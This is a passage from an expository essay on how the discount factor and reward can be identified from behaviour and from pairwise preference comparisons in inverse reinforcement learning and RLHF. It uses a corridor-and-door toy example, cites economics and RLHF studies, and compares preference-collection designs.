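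A 2015 study by Finkelstein and colleagues offers a more convincing case from health insurance. People in an American drug plan paid 25% of the price of their medicines until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full price until it reached $5,726. The price of today's prescription is the same whether someone has spent $1,000 or $2,400, so someone who cuts back as she approaches $2,510 must be thinking about the price she will pay later. Similarly, some drivers buy petrol more often as they get closer to a loyalty reward, although the next tank is no more useful to them than the last.

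A deadline provides the same kind of variation. If the corridor agent has one step left, going through the door is worth 1 less than waiting, because the agent has no time to enjoy the room. With two steps left it is worth 0.1 less, and with three it is worth 0.71 more. The second step adds 0.9 and the third adds 0.81, and the ratio of these gains is the discount factor, γ = 0.9. Dividing the first gain by γ also shows that the agent earns 1 more per step in the room than in the corridor. These calculations work because the reward does not depend on the time left and the agent expects nothing after the deadline. Cao and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the transition law, an analyst who knows γ and the final payoff can identify the reward up to a constant from a single agent with a deadline.

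All of these results assume that the distribution of the random shocks is known. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that, with almost no assumption about that distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 again fits the data.

### Restrictions on the shape of the payoff

An analyst who doesn't know that two rewards are equal may still know something about how rewards vary. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) uses assumptions that economists already make for other reasons, such as that profit rises with market demand or that costs are proportional to prices. For each trial value of γ, the analyst works out which payoff functions fit the choices, and she rejects that value if none has the assumed shape.

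To identify the rewards, values and discount factor, she needs at least one more restriction than there are states. The corridor example has two states, so three restrictions are enough. Suppose she knows that waiting earns 0, staying in the room earns 1 and leaving it earns 0. The advantages then imply that V(1) = 0.8/(1 − γ), V(2) = 1/(1 − γ) and V(2) − γV(1) = 2.8. Only γ = 0.9 satisfies all three equations.

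Hao and colleagues don't always need an anchor. In one of their simulations, a firm decides whether to operate in a market. The analyst knows how much the firm earns before fixed costs, but not its fixed costs, its entry cost or what it could recover by closing down. If she assumes that these three amounts don't depend on demand, the choices identify the discount factor, which is 0.95 in the simulation, but not the amounts. If she also assumes that fixed and entry costs are proportional to a cost index, the choices identify the amounts as well.

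Weaker assumptions give a range for the discount factor, γ. In a second simulated market, inequalities alone narrowed γ to between 0.939 and 0.972. Hao and colleagues also studied real crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, in fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Assuming only that the payoff rises with market profitability, they found a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848.

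Most studies fix the discount factor at a value between 0.9 and 0.99. If the assumption holds, such a value would have been wrong for these fields. Borrowing an estimate from another setting is also risky. Lau cites a study of consumer goods whose estimates ranged from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter.

### Agents with different planning horizons

Two agents with different discount factors can replace two environments. Suppose a second agent shares the corridor agent's rewards but has γ = 0.8. Its advantage is −0.6 for waiting and −2.6 for leaving the room. An analyst who knows both discount factors can solve for the rewards up to a constant, as with the jammed door. Rolland and colleagues show that this works when the available actions lead to sufficiently different next states.

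But if she believes that the second agent's discount factor is 0.5, she will infer rewards of 0 for waiting, 0.35 for going through the door, 0.85 for staying in the room and −1.5 for leaving it. These rewards fit both agents perfectly, and they imply that the agents enjoy going through the door.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a goal but have different, unknown discount factors. Doctors in an intensive care unit, for instance, may agree about what is good for a patient but differ in how quickly they take her off a ventilator. Yao and colleagues prove that, with the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the experts' behavior or only one does, up to a constant, and it may be wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit.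 They assume that the reward depends only on the state, which makes wrong discount factors easier to rule out. They also found that extending an older method could assign the same discount factor to several experts, so they developed two algorithms that avoid this.

The analysis is valid only if the doctors share a goal. If one doctor removes the ventilator early because she worries more about infections, the analyst will mistake her different reward for impatience.

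### The discount factor in pairwise comparisons

A rater who judges clips by discounted partial return can reveal γ without any of these restrictions. One-step clips show that going through the door scores 1 less than waiting in the corridor, and that staying in the room scores 1 more. The analyst then asks for a comparison of two-step clips that both start in the corridor. In one, the agent goes through the door and stays in the room. In the other, it waits twice. The difference in scores is

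−1 + γ × 1 = −0.1,

so γ = 0.9. The second step of the first clip shows a reward whose size the analyst already knows, and the only question is how much the rater marks it down for coming later.

The result depends on the scoring rule. If the rater adds a correct forecast of later rewards, as in bootstrapped return, the three differences become 0.8, 2.8 and 1.52 instead of −1, 1 and −0.1. An analyst who still assumes partial return will solve 0.8 + 2.8γ = 1.52 and conclude that γ is 0.26. The rater appears very impatient because the analyst doesn't account for how far ahead she looks.

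Clips that end in the same state avoid this mistake, because the forecasts cancel if the clips are also equally long. Four comparisons are enough in the example:

| First clip | Second clip | Both end in | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room | Go through door | room | 2 |
| Wait | Leave room | corridor | 0 |
| Go through door, leave | Wait, wait | corridor | −1 |
| Go through door, stay | Wait, go through door | room | 0.8 |

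The first three rows determine the rewards up to a constant. The difference in the last row must then equal 2γ − 1, which again gives γ = 0.9.

If the rater instead scores a clip by the plain sum of its advantages, no comparison in a single environment reveals γ, however long the clips are, because using the table of advantages as the reward predicts the same answers at any γ. Comparisons could reveal a discount factor if the rater gave less weight to mistakes later in the clip, as Hejna and colleagues assume. But that factor would describe how she weights moments in a clip, which may differ from how she weights the future when judging whether an action is good.

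The regret rater's preferences before and after the door jams together identify γ. The jam raises the regret of leaving the room from 2.8 to 10, because the agent can no longer get back in. This increase of 7.2 must equal γ times the fall in the corridor's value. The advantage of waiting is −0.8 before the jam and 0 after, which implies that the corridor's value fell by 0.8/(1 − γ). So 0.8γ/(1 − γ) = 7.2, and γ = 0.9. In this example, one change to the environment is enough to identify the discount factor, as well as the reward up to a constant.

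### Designs for collecting preferences

**Different starting states.** Comparisons of behaviour from different starting states can reveal how much better one state is than another. Christiano and colleagues collected such comparisons, as did Knox and colleagues in the delivery study, but many data sets lack them. Chatbot raters, for example, usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Theoretical work also often assumes that both trajectories start from the same state, as in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023).

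However, clips that start from different states are harder to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people struggle to compare trajectories that are not roughly alike. A rater choosing between a good answer to a dull question and a poor answer to an interesting one may judge the questions instead of the answers. Different starting states also don't help separate reward from value if the rater judges by regret, because she adjusts for where each clip began.

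Pairs that end in the same state remove the rater's forecast from the comparison and, in Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, speed up learning. The starting states should still differ, because undiscounted shaping also cancels if they match. Such pairs can also help reveal a regret rater, who is indifferent between going through the door and staying in the room.

This approach is limited because final states rarely match exactly outside simple grids. With videos of a real kitchen, a developer has to decide which differences between final states matter, and if she wrongly ignores one, the estimated reward will again include part of the forecast.

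Comparing clips of different lengths can determine the constant that comparisons of equally long clips leave free. The formal setup in Dandekar and colleagues, for example, includes only pairs of equal length. Both delivery studies added pairs of different lengths, and learning under the partial-return rule improved. But the analyst must make an assumption about what the rater thinks happens after the shorter clip ends.

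**Different delays.** The two-step comparison above is a poor way to measure γ. The rater chooses the first clip 47.5% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 50% of the time if γ is 1, so it would take about 1,600 answers to reduce the standard error to half of that gap. A longer delay is far more informative. Suppose one clip contains a single reward of 1 after ten steps and the other contains none. The rater chooses the first 59% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 73% of the time if γ is 1, so about 50 answers are enough to reduce the standard error to half of the gap.

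But longer clips are also harder to judge. If the rater's noise is nearly three times as large for ten-step clips as for one-step clips, a patient rater will choose the first clip 59% of the time too, and the analyst will mistake the noise for impatience. Adding long clips whose reward comes at the start would separate the two explanations, but would require more questions.

**A changed environment.** Changing the transition law can separate reward from value when raters judge by regret. This takes more work than the other designs because the developer has to build a second environment and teach it to the raters, who then have to work out the best actions again. Rolland and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents rather than human raters. They suggest that the data could also come from one person whose surroundings change over time, as long as her reward stays the same and she adapts.

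The main danger is that the rater doesn't adapt. Suppose the developer jams the door but the rater doesn't realize it, so her answers stay the same. The analyst sees that she still prefers pushing to waiting by 0.8, assumes she knows both actions now lead to the corridor, and concludes that she enjoys pushing. Solving the equations gives V(1) = V(2), and the fitted rewards are her old advantages plus a constant. To avoid mistaking advantage for reward in this way, the analyst should first check that raters know what each action now does.

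A developer can ask a rater for her forecast. Suppose a rater who judges by bootstrapped return prefers going through the door to waiting by 0.8 points, and the developer learns that she values being in the room 2 points more than being in the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the developer can subtract 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from 0.8 to recover the true difference in reward, −1. This would work even for pairs that start in the same state.

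Few people could report their forecast in points, and their points might not match the scale of the logistic formula. It would be better to ask the rater which of the two places she would prefer the agent to start from, before anything has happened. She would choose the room 88% of the time, which corresponds to 2 points. For a chatbot, the developer could show the rater two unfinished conversations and ask which she would rather continue.

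Asking raters about their expectations can change their comparisons, since a rater who has just thought about the future may give it more weight in the next one. Dandekar and colleagues' priming experiment came closest to testing this design with people, but it changed the raters' beliefs instead of asking about them. To detect any effect of the questions, a developer could ask them of a random half of the raters and check whether the two halves compare the clips in the same way.
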